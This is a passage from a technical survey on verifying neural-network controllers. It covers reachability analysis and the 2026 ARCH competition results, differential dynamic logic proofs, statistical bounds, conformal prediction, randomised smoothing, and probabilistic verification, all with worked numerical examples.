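4. Discard the old commands and repeat from the new set of states.

If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the set is an over-approximation and may include states the system cannot reach. CORA therefore also simulates random runs to look for real violations, and confirms any it finds with reachability analysis, since an ordinary simulation is not a sound proof.

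The difficult part is keeping track of which command belongs to which state. For example, suppose a plant follows x′ = u and a network computes u = −x. (Two ReLUs are enough, since −x = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).) If each command is held for 0.5 seconds, a system that starts at x ends the cycle at x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so starting states in [1, 2] end in [0.5, 1].

Interval analysis gives a much wider range, [0, 1.5]. It stores [1, 2] for the state and [−2, −1] for the command, so it allows the state 1 to occur with the command −2, which the network gives only when the state is 2. Each cycle halves the width of the true range but increases the width of the computed one by half. After ten cycles, the computed range is about 58 times as wide as the starting range, while the true range is about a thousandth as wide.

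Zonotopes avoid this by using the same noise symbol e for both quantities:

x = 1.5 + 0.5e
u = −1.5 − 0.5e
x + 0.5u = 0.75 + 0.25e

This gives exactly [0.5, 1]. But the equations for real plants include squares, products and sines, which curve the reachable set, so a flat-sided zonotope fits it poorly.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor model describes a curved set with a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. For the plant x′ = −x, with a starting value x₀ in [1, 2], the state at any time t up to 0.1 seconds is

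x₀(1 − t + t²/2) + r, with r between −0.0004 and 0

The polynomial preserves the link to the starting value, but the interval for r does not. Each cycle adds new errors and passes the old ones through the network and plant again, so the errors can grow as the intervals did in the previous example. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the slowness of two earlier tools to rapid growth of these error intervals.

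A polynomial zonotope is a zonotope in which the shared symbols can also be multiplied together. For example, the pair (e, e²) traces part of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent. Errors get separate symbols, which according to Kochdumper and colleagues prevents the rapid growth seen in Taylor models.

Polynomial zonotopes can also fit the network more closely. For a ReLU with input range [−2, 2], the method can use the curve (z + 2)²/8, which is never below the ReLU's output and never more than 0.5 above it. The parallel lines of an ordinary zonotope are 1 apart, so the curve halves the height of the error band. However, the number of terms increases with every layer, and simplifying the expression to save time makes it less precise.

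Splitting the starting set and analysing each piece separately also reduces error. If we cut [1, 2] into ten equal pieces in the earlier example, interval analysis gives [0.45, 1.05] after one cycle, which is close to the true range. But each piece still grows by half in every cycle, so splitting only delays the problem. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of uncertain quantities, since cutting six of them into four ranges each produces 4,096 pieces.

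### The 2026 competition for control loops

The ARCH workshop holds an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse control loops containing networks. The four participating tools in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds from CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it analyses the network with zonotopes.

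The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the image classifiers in the network verification competition.

In the cruise control benchmark, one car follows another when the leading car suddenly brakes. Each car's position, speed v and acceleration a change according to

position′ = v
v′ = a
a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

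where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air drag. The leading car's command is −2 throughout. A network with five layers of 20 neurons gives the following car a new command every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the following car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The starting conditions are:

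| | Leading car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The distance between the cars must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed for five seconds. All four tools proved this, taking between 0.12 seconds (immrax) and 3.2 seconds (CORA).

The requirement is fairly easy to meet. At the start, the cars are at least 79 metres apart and need a gap of about 52 metres. Even if the following car ignored the leading car and held its speed at 30.2 metres per second, the gap would still be about 67 metres after five seconds. The gap would become too small before the seventh second. The proof therefore provides little evidence that the network brakes when it has to.

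Other benchmarks were harder. The table gives times in seconds for properties that at least one tool proved. It also includes the docking benchmark, which no tool proved.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Undecided |
| Navigation, conventional training | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
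| Navigation, training on sets | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result listed | Undecided |

CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes, which accounts for much of its time. CORA's polynomial zonotopes probably preserved enough of the links between states and commands to make such fine splitting unnecessary. JuliaReach could prove the property only when the range of each of the six uncertain starting quantities was narrowed to 1 per cent of its original width. But CORA failed on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach settled with 225 boxes.

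The docking benchmark limits a spacecraft's speed to 0.2 metres per second plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying this benchmark to the nonlinear requirement. The starting set also includes speeds very close to the limit. At the corner nearest the target, the fastest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so a small over-approximation can exceed the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after the range of starting velocities was halved.

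In the cart-pole benchmark, a network must balance a pole on a moving cart, issuing a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Errors can therefore build up over 500 cycles, compared with 50 for cruise control. CORA was the only tool to prove the property, and it did so only after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original starting set.

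How developers train a controller can matter more for verification than the choice of tool. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark includes two alternative controllers, networks of the same size, one trained conventionally on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second.

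The results for immrax are not directly comparable with the others because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously, which can change the verdict. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified a pendulum benchmark with commands held for 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a violation in the continuous version.

The tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster. For example, its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

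### Proving a rule for unlimited time

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period, but a cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip lasts. One way to prove this is to find a rule for safe actions, prove by induction that following it always keeps the system safe, and check that the network follows it.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for such proofs. It describes the controller and the plant together as a program that can contain differential equations. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it for a car at position x that must not pass a stop sign at position m. The car can brake at a rate b or accelerate at a rate A, and it makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. Slightly simplified, the claim is:

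```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  →
[ ( (a := −b  ∪  (?C; a := A)) ;
    (x′ = v, v′ = a, for at most ε seconds, with v ≥ 0) )* ]
x ≤ m
```

The symbol ∪ means the controller may choose either action, ?C means it may accelerate only if condition C holds, and the star means the cycle may repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the car starts with enough room to stop, it never passes the sign, whatever permitted choices the controller makes.

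Condition C is

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

It ensures that the car could accelerate for ε seconds and still have room to brake. For example, suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1. It needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes immediately. If it first accelerates for 0.1 seconds, it travels 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs about 40.8 metres to stop. C therefore allows acceleration only if the sign is at least 42.8 metres away.

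The proof uses the starting condition, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every cycle. Full braking preserves it, and so does accelerating when C holds. The invariant implies that the car has not passed the sign, because v² cannot be negative. By induction, the car is safe for any number of cycles.

Engineers can carry out such proofs in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. Platzer (2019) notes in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that the soundness of its proofs depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of its code being correct. Engineers do not need to know condition C in advance, because a proof attempt without it fails and shows what is missing. The rule does not specify which safe action to take, so a network can learn to choose actions that save energy or give a smoother ride.

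### Checking a network against the rule

To connect a network to such a proof, a verifier must show that the network's command obeys the rule in every state satisfying the invariant. This property involves only the network's inputs and outputs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves that the property is enough to guarantee the safety of the whole loop for unlimited time. After retraining the network, engineers have to repeat only this check, as with the contracts described earlier.

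Ordinary verifiers cannot check the rule directly, since it contains terms such as v² and they accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' tool encloses each nonlinear term between linear approximations and passes the resulting linear queries to the nnenum verifier. A counterexample from nnenum may be an artefact of the approximation, but it lies in a region where the ReLU network is linear, so another solver can test that region against the original nonlinear constraints. The combined method is therefore sound and complete.

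In one test, a cruise control network with 256 ReLUs gave unsafe commands for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of those commands caused crashes. The network was retrained twice, with some of the runs starting in the regions where it had failed. It could then be proved safe except when the cars were less than 8 centimetres apart and moving at similar speeds, a case that an emergency brake could handle. The final check took 124 seconds.

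Teuber and colleagues also ran four reachability tools on 0.009 per cent of the same states. One took nearly 12 minutes to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three were inconclusive. The tools came from the 2022 competition, so newer versions might do better, but none of them attempts to prove safety for unlimited time.

For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method checked networks with 270 ReLUs against a rule from earlier research. It assumed that the other aircraft was flying level and ignored advice of "clear of conflict". The networks were safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but not in the other six cases. In one counterexample, a network reversed its earlier advice to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

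In a third experiment, the network steered a simulated airship through turbulence for 30,000 time steps without crashing, yet the method found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The simulation had missed them because they cause trouble only after rare sequences of gusts. A command that breaks the rule does not always lead to an accident, because the rule is sufficient for safety but may also forbid some harmless actions.

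Someone must also supply a rule and its proof for the method to work. Researchers have already proved suitable rules for aircraft and trains, but a new kind of system may have none. A later section covers certificate functions, which a program can sometimes learn for this purpose. Scale is another limit, as the largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs.

Proofs that hold for unlimited time still depend on assumptions about the surroundings. Fulton and colleagues list three: the system knows where the relevant objects are, the model includes every action the other agents might take, and the model's physics is accurate enough. Teuber and colleagues' cruise control proof assumes that the car in front never changes speed, so it does not cover the sudden braking in the competition's benchmark.

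The assumption that object positions are known is probably the hardest to justify. Platzer notes that proofs can allow for sensor errors with a known bound, but considers establishing such bounds the real challenge. This is especially difficult for controllers that rely on cameras, which a later section discusses.

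## Statistical guarantees from samples

Nobody can list every picture a car's camera might take, so it is very hard to prove a limit on the error of the network that reads those pictures. But engineers can measure the error on a sample of pictures, or run the whole car many times and count the failures. Statistical methods turn these measurements into claims with a stated confidence or probability.

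### Counting failures

Suppose a system fails on each run with an unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. If each run is an hour of driving, that is about 340,000 years.

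The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples that contain failures. After k failures in n runs, the bound is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would happen at least 5 per cent of the time. For 100 runs, the bound is 3.0 per cent after no failures and 4.7 per cent after one.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the system, so a car with a very large network needs no more runs than the toy network. However, the runs must be independent and sampled from the conditions in which the system will be used. If engineers fix a fault after a failed run, they have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

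Statistical model checking applies these ideas to requirements over time. A program simulates the system repeatedly, checks each run against a formula in a language such as STL, and treats the verdicts as independent yes-or-no trials. Ordinary model checking explores every behaviour of a mathematical model, but the statistical version needs only the runs. To estimate the failure rate to within ε with confidence 1 − α, it is enough to have

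n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

which is 18,445 runs for an error of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence.

Often testers only need to know whether the failure rate is acceptably low. With Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, they check runs one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is acceptable, a rate of 1 per cent is not, and the testers tolerate a risk of about 5 per cent for each of two mistakes, rejecting an acceptable system and passing an unacceptable one. A system then passes after 326 clean runs and is rejected if it fails twice in the first 180. A later section covers methods for estimating the rates of very rare failures with fewer runs.

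*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) checked a learned policy for the racing game Mario Kart against STL rules such as a speed limit. The policy was recorded on 100 runs of one track with the same starting conditions, so the runs differed only through its random choices. Even if all 100 runs had obeyed a rule, the policy could break it on up to 3 per cent of runs, and that bound would apply only to the same track and starting conditions.

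### Choosing and assessing a controller with the same data

The binomial bounds assume that nobody used the test runs to choose the controller. Suppose 1,000 controllers each fail on 5 per cent of runs, and engineers test all of them on the same 100 runs. About six controllers will pass every run by luck, and the 3 per cent bound will be false for all six.

Testing the chosen controller on new runs solves this problem. When runs are scarce, engineers can instead use a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It covers a controller that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q. Before seeing any data, the engineers choose a starting distribution P. With confidence 1 − δ, the following then holds for every Q at once:

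true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q away from P. Suppose P gives equal weight to 1,000 candidate drone controllers. Engineers test them all on 1,000 random obstacle courses and keep one that crashed on 5 per cent of the courses. The divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so with 95 per cent confidence the true crash rate is at most 5 + 8.4 = 13.4 per cent. For a single controller chosen before testing, the Clopper–Pearson bound would have been about 6.3 per cent.

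Training a large network can move Q much further from P. With a divergence of 200, the bound in this example would be 37 per cent. But the bound holds for every Q, so engineers can train the controller to minimise the bound itself, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

The scenario approach is useful when engineers have only a few numbers to choose. They choose d numbers by convex optimisation so that a requirement holds in all n sampled cases. The probability that the result will violate the requirement in more than a fraction ε of new cases is then at most

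Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. Take the car in a crosswind, and suppose we want limits on how far it drifts under its learned controller. We record n simulated drives and, for each of ten moments, choose the narrowest band around the centre line that contains the car in every drive. This sets ten numbers. With 1,568 drives, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of new drives will leave the bands. If all ten bands must have the same width, d is 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, the formula for clean runs, so 299 drives are enough.

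The controller in this example can be any network, because the optimisation uses only the recorded positions. Choosing the network's weights this way is harder, since that problem is not convex and has far more than ten variables. According to the survey, researchers have recently extended the approach to nonconvex problems.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also establish local robustness for networks too large for exhaustive search. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, a program makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. This answer is an estimate of g(x), the answer f would give most often over infinitely many such copies.

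Suppose f gives the top class on at least a fraction p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the source of the standard guarantee, which is that g gives the same class for every image within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

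Moving an image by a distance d moves its cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the network's answer changes at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The top class's share of the copies then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half while d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). *Position* (2025) gives a version that also uses an upper bound q on the runner-up's share, with radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

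Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound. If 299 copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. The radius grows slowly as copies are added. With σ at 0.5, 200 unanimous copies give a radius of about 1.09 and 100,000 give about 2.01. Increasing σ enlarges the radius with less computation than adding copies, but the extra noise makes the images harder to classify.

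*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that far more inputs withstood attacks than received a certificate, with a gap of up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The researchers attribute the gap to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is conservative with 200 samples. They designed the attacks against a different model, so weak attacks probably explain some of the gap too.

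A network usually needs training on noisy images before smoothing works. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, measuring distance as the sum of all pixel changes. The table gives the percentage of images certified with the correct class at two radii.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
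| Lécuyer and colleagues (2019), without training on noise | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| Lécuyer and colleagues (2019), with training on noise | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Yang and colleagues (2020), with training on noise | 69.8 | 29.2 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing (2026), uniform noise | 86.1 | 81.0 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10.6 per cent is about what guessing would achieve. The 2026 method's results look far better, but they depend on how well a linear approximation fits the network near each image, because the method uses that approximation to calculate the effect of the noise by formula. The sampling argument works for any network.

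A smoothing certificate applies to g rather than f, so a deployed system must run the network hundreds of times for each decision. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others, as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) notes. The section on language models covers similar certificates for prompts.

### Conformal prediction

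Conformal prediction puts an error bar around a network's output without assuming anything about how the network works. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and we want a circle around the predicted position that contains the true one 90 per cent of the time. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the network on one part of the data.
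2. Run it on 99 other examples and record a score for each, here the distance between the predicted and true positions.
3. Sort the 99 scores and call the 90th smallest C.
4. Draw a circle of radius C around each new prediction.

Suppose the 99 scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Then the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we sort them all together. It is at most C exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, so the circle contains the pedestrian with a probability of 90 per cent.

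For n examples and a permitted failure probability δ, conformal prediction takes the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise the probability of coverage. The rank must not exceed n, so 90 per cent coverage needs at least 9 examples and 99.9 per cent needs at least 999. A failure probability of one in a billion needs about a billion examples, so conformal prediction does not remove the need for very large samples to show that failures are very rare.

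The score can be any number computed from an example, including the STL margin of a whole run. After 100 runs like those in the Mario Kart study, the chance that a new run has a smaller margin than all of them is at most 1 in 101. A later section covers runtime monitors that use conformal prediction.

### Planning a path around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses these circles to plan the path of a robot or car. At every step, a network predicts the pedestrians' paths, and the planner looks for a path that stays at least the required distance plus C from each predicted position. The robot or car moves one step along that path, and the process repeats.

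A vehicle has to be safe at every step of a trip. If each of T steps has a failure probability of at most δ/T, the whole trip has a failure probability of at most δ. For a 20-step trip to be safe with at least 95 per cent probability, each step needs 99.75 per cent coverage. With 2,000 calibration examples, C is then the 1,996th smallest score.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, the circles drawn at the start contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6 per cent), compared with a target of 95 per cent. Adding up the failure probabilities of the steps is cautious because a prediction that is wrong at one step is often wrong at the next. Replanning at each step gave more direct paths than following a single plan made at the start, when predictions of the last steps were least accurate.

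The team then simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound puts the failure rate below 4.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just meeting the 5 per cent target. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the team used the smallest of several calculated radii for each prediction distance and allowed the planner to relax the safety distance when necessary. The result is therefore good evidence about the planner as tested, but it does not confirm the guarantee.

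### What 90 per cent coverage leaves out

The 90 per cent is an average over both the calibration examples and the new case, which statisticians call marginal coverage. An unlucky set of 99 examples can give a circle that is too small. For continuous scores, the true coverage of C follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, so about 6 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 85 per cent. Using the 95th smallest score instead makes the circle larger, and about 97 per cent of calibration sets then give at least 90 per cent coverage.

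Marginal coverage also gives no guarantee for a particular pedestrian. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the circles could contain every adult and no children and still have 90 per cent coverage. Lindemann and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. A partial remedy is to train a second network to estimate the size of the error, and to divide each score by that estimate. This makes the circles larger where the second network predicts a large error, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

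### When the controller changes its own data

The planner's guarantee assumes that pedestrians behave the same way whatever the car does. Suppose engineers collect calibration data with a slow car and obtain a small circle. The planner can now let the car drive faster or closer to pedestrians, who may react by stopping or stepping back. Their new paths are not exchangeable with those in the calibration data, so the proof no longer applies. Collecting new data changes the circle, which changes the car's behaviour again.

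Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from the car. With a target of 90 per cent, coverage fell to nearly zero for methods that calibrated only once, and also in the early rounds when they recalibrated after each change of plan but did not allow for the pedestrian's next reaction.

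Their repair makes that allowance. After each round, the new radius has to satisfy

new radius ≥ measured radius + κ × |new radius − old radius|

where κ limits how much the others' paths can change for each unit of change in the radius. When the measured radius is smaller than the old one, the smallest solution is

new radius = (measured radius + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ)

In a test with six drones, the initial radius was 8 metres, the measured radius was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. This gives a new radius of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/(1 + 0.6) = 3.82 metres. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above 90 per cent in both the drone and pedestrian tests.

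The method must start with a radius already known to be safe, which makes the first plans very cautious. It also needs new data in every round, with 1,000 runs per round in the pedestrian test and 200 in the drone test. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be less than 1/3, so it does not cover the drone test, although the radius did settle there. The drone test was also an easy test of safety, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, and none of the methods caused any.

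*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) presents a method that also recalibrates repeatedly as the vehicle's behaviour changes, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods.

### Repairs for other changes in conditions

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as weather or traffic. Statisticians call any difference between the calibration data and the data in use a distribution shift. It can invalidate every guarantee in this section that relies on a sample of runs or examples. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems funded a project at Virginia Tech and Berkeley on distribution shift in power systems.

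Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. It works when only the inputs have changed and engineers know how much more or less likely each input has become. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these changes in likelihood are hard to compute for high-dimensional data, which has held back practical use.

Robust conformal prediction requires only an upper limit on the size of the shift, and enlarges the region enough to maintain coverage under any shift within that limit. If the limit is large, the region may become infinite and useless. Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. It enlarges the region after a miss and shrinks it slightly after a success, so that average coverage approaches the target over a long period. But failures could still cluster in, say, the first hour of a snowstorm.

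Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the drawback of the robust method by generating calibration data for the current conditions. They trained a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, to produce prediction errors typical of a measurable condition such as traffic density. The planner measures the condition, generates matching errors and adds an allowance for the difference between generated and real errors.

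They tested this in ten simulated environments, using data from five of them to train the diffusion model. The condition was the sideways speed of other road users. With the allowance, coverage met the 90 per cent target in all ten environments, including the five not used for training. Without it, generated data alone still led to safety violations when the vehicle followed a fixed plan.

Planning a step took about 42 milliseconds without generated data and up to half a second with it. The researchers consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advances in steps of 0.125 seconds, so a vehicle could not replan at every step if planning took half a second. Estimating the allowance also requires some real data. For conditions without data, the researchers combine data from the most similar conditions, which gives a reliable guarantee only if the errors change gradually from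 one condition to the next.

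## Computing failure probabilities from a model

If engineers can state how likely each input or event is, they can calculate the failure probability instead of estimating it from test runs. The calculation has no sampling error and can produce figures as low as one in a billion, but it is valid only if the stated likelihoods are right.

### One network with random inputs

Suppose the toy network's two inputs are independent and uniform over [−1, 1], and y must be at most 1.5. The network is linear on each of its four triangles, so the part of each triangle that violates the requirement has straight sides and an area we can calculate:

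- Right triangle, where y = 2x₁: the violation covers x₁ > 0.75, an area of 7/16.
- Top triangle, where y = x₁ + x₂: the violation covers a small corner with area 1/16.
- Bottom triangle, where y = x₁ − x₂: also 1/16, by symmetry.
- Left triangle, where y = 0: no violation.

The total is 9/16. The whole square has area 4, so the failure probability is 9/64, or about 14.1 per cent.

This figure depends on the inputs being independent. The requirement always fails when x₁ is above 0.75 and never fails when x₁ is below 0.5, but between these values, whether it fails depends on x₂. If each input is still uniform but x₂ always equals x₁, the failure probability drops to 1/8. If x₂ tends to be near 1 or −1 whenever x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.75, the probability can be as high as 1/4. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes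 a way to compute guaranteed bounds when engineers know only part of the dependence between inputs, but nobody has implemented it yet.

Adding up areas is impractical for large networks because they have too many linear regions. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that no shortcut is likely to work for every network. They considered inputs with a fixed number of digits, so that violations can be counted, and showed that counting them is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where a computer can check each solution quickly.

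The logic puzzles from the verification competition show why counting is hard. If each of a puzzle's n variables is true or false with equal probability, the chance that a random assignment solves the puzzle is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. For example, the single clause "a or not b or c" is false for one of its eight assignments, so the chance is 7/8. A program that could compute the exact failure probability of any network could therefore count the solutions of any such puzzle. Counting has to account for every solution, whereas an ordinary verifier can stop at the first one.

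### Bounding the probability with boxes

In practice, tools compute a range that must contain the failure probability. They cut the input space into boxes and bound the network's output on each box with a method such as CROWN. A box is proved if the bounds show that every input in it meets the requirement, refuted if they show that every input violates it, and otherwise undecided. When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides.

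The failure probability is at least the total probability of the refuted boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes. The table shows how these bounds change on the toy network as we repeatedly halve the sides of the boxes.

| Boxes | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Range for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 0.25 |
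| 64 | 52 | 8 | 4 | 0.125 to 0.1875 |

(In the last row, y is exactly 1.5 along one edge of some refuted boxes, but an edge has zero probability.) The true value, 0.1406, is always inside the range. A real tool saves time by splitting only undecided boxes, usually starting with the most probable.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies this method to a safety property of three ACAS Xu networks, with uniformly distributed inputs. The table compares the paper's probability ranges, in per cent, with exact values from the counting tool ProVe_SLR.

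| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0 to 3.31 | 0 to 1.55 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 | 4 h 35 min |

The user can stop the program at any time and still get a valid range, apart from possible rounding errors, which the method does not yet cover. The exact tool took hours even though it ran on faster hardware. Real encounters between aircraft are not uniformly distributed, so none of these figures is a failure rate per flight.

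In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts more carefully. Their tool samples inputs, finds those whose outputs are close to violating the requirement, and places the cuts so that large boxes fall entirely on one side of the boundary. They tested it on nine ACAS Xu networks, whose five inputs followed a normal distribution. The probability ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute on a GPU. ProbStar, a method from the Nebraska-Lincoln team, gave wider ranges on all nine networks and took 145 to 747 seconds on a CPU.

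Li and colleagues also report that a basic version of the method by Boetius and colleagues timed out after two hours on every network. This comparison is harsh because it counts only finished runs, even though an unfinished run would still have produced a valid range.

For the network with the narrowest range, the new tool showed that the failure probability is at most 1.5 per cent. About 200 random samples without a failure would support the same limit with 95 per cent confidence, and would take almost no time. The calculated limit is certain if the model is right, but it is too high to show that failures are rare. The results were weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, where the ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide.

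The number of inputs is the main obstacle to splitting the input space into boxes. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits on whether a ReLU is on or off, as ordinary verifiers do. In its experiments, the task was to decide whether a network kept the right answer with at least 95 per cent probability under random input noise. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 units, one version of BaB-prob settled every case within two minutes, while the box method settled 23 per cent. On ACAS Xu, which has far fewer inputs, the box method settled 92 per cent and BaB-prob settled 48 per cent.

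Splitting on ReLUs produces regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities are hard to calculate when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities by random sampling, so in practice their answers hold with a stated confidence, usually above 99.99 per cent, rather than with certainty.

### Markov models of a whole system

If one network fails on one input, this need not cause an accident, since a car usually has several chances to detect an obstacle. A Markov chain can model such a sequence of events. It has a set of states and probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the current state.

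Suppose a car's detector looks for an obstacle at three distances, called far, middle and near, and misses it with probability 0.1 each time. If the detector sees the obstacle, the car stops safely. If it misses all three times, the car hits the obstacle. The chain has a state for each look and two end states, "stopped" and "collided". We can find the probability of a collision from each state by working backwards:

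p(near) = 0.1
p(middle) = 0.1 × p(near) = 0.01
p(far) = 0.1 × p(middle) = 0.001

So the car hits one obstacle in a thousand, provided that the misses are independent. But misses often have a common cause. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera on 10 per cent of approaches, and the detector then misses with probability 0.91 at each look. On all other approaches it misses with probability 0.01. The average miss rate is still 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1, but the probability of a collision is now

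0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.075

This collision probability is 75 times as high as before. A test on separate pictures would give a miss rate of 0.1 in both cases, so it could not reveal the difference. An error in the miss rate matters much less here. If the rate were 0.12 instead of 0.1 and the misses were independent, the collision probability would rise only to 0.0017.

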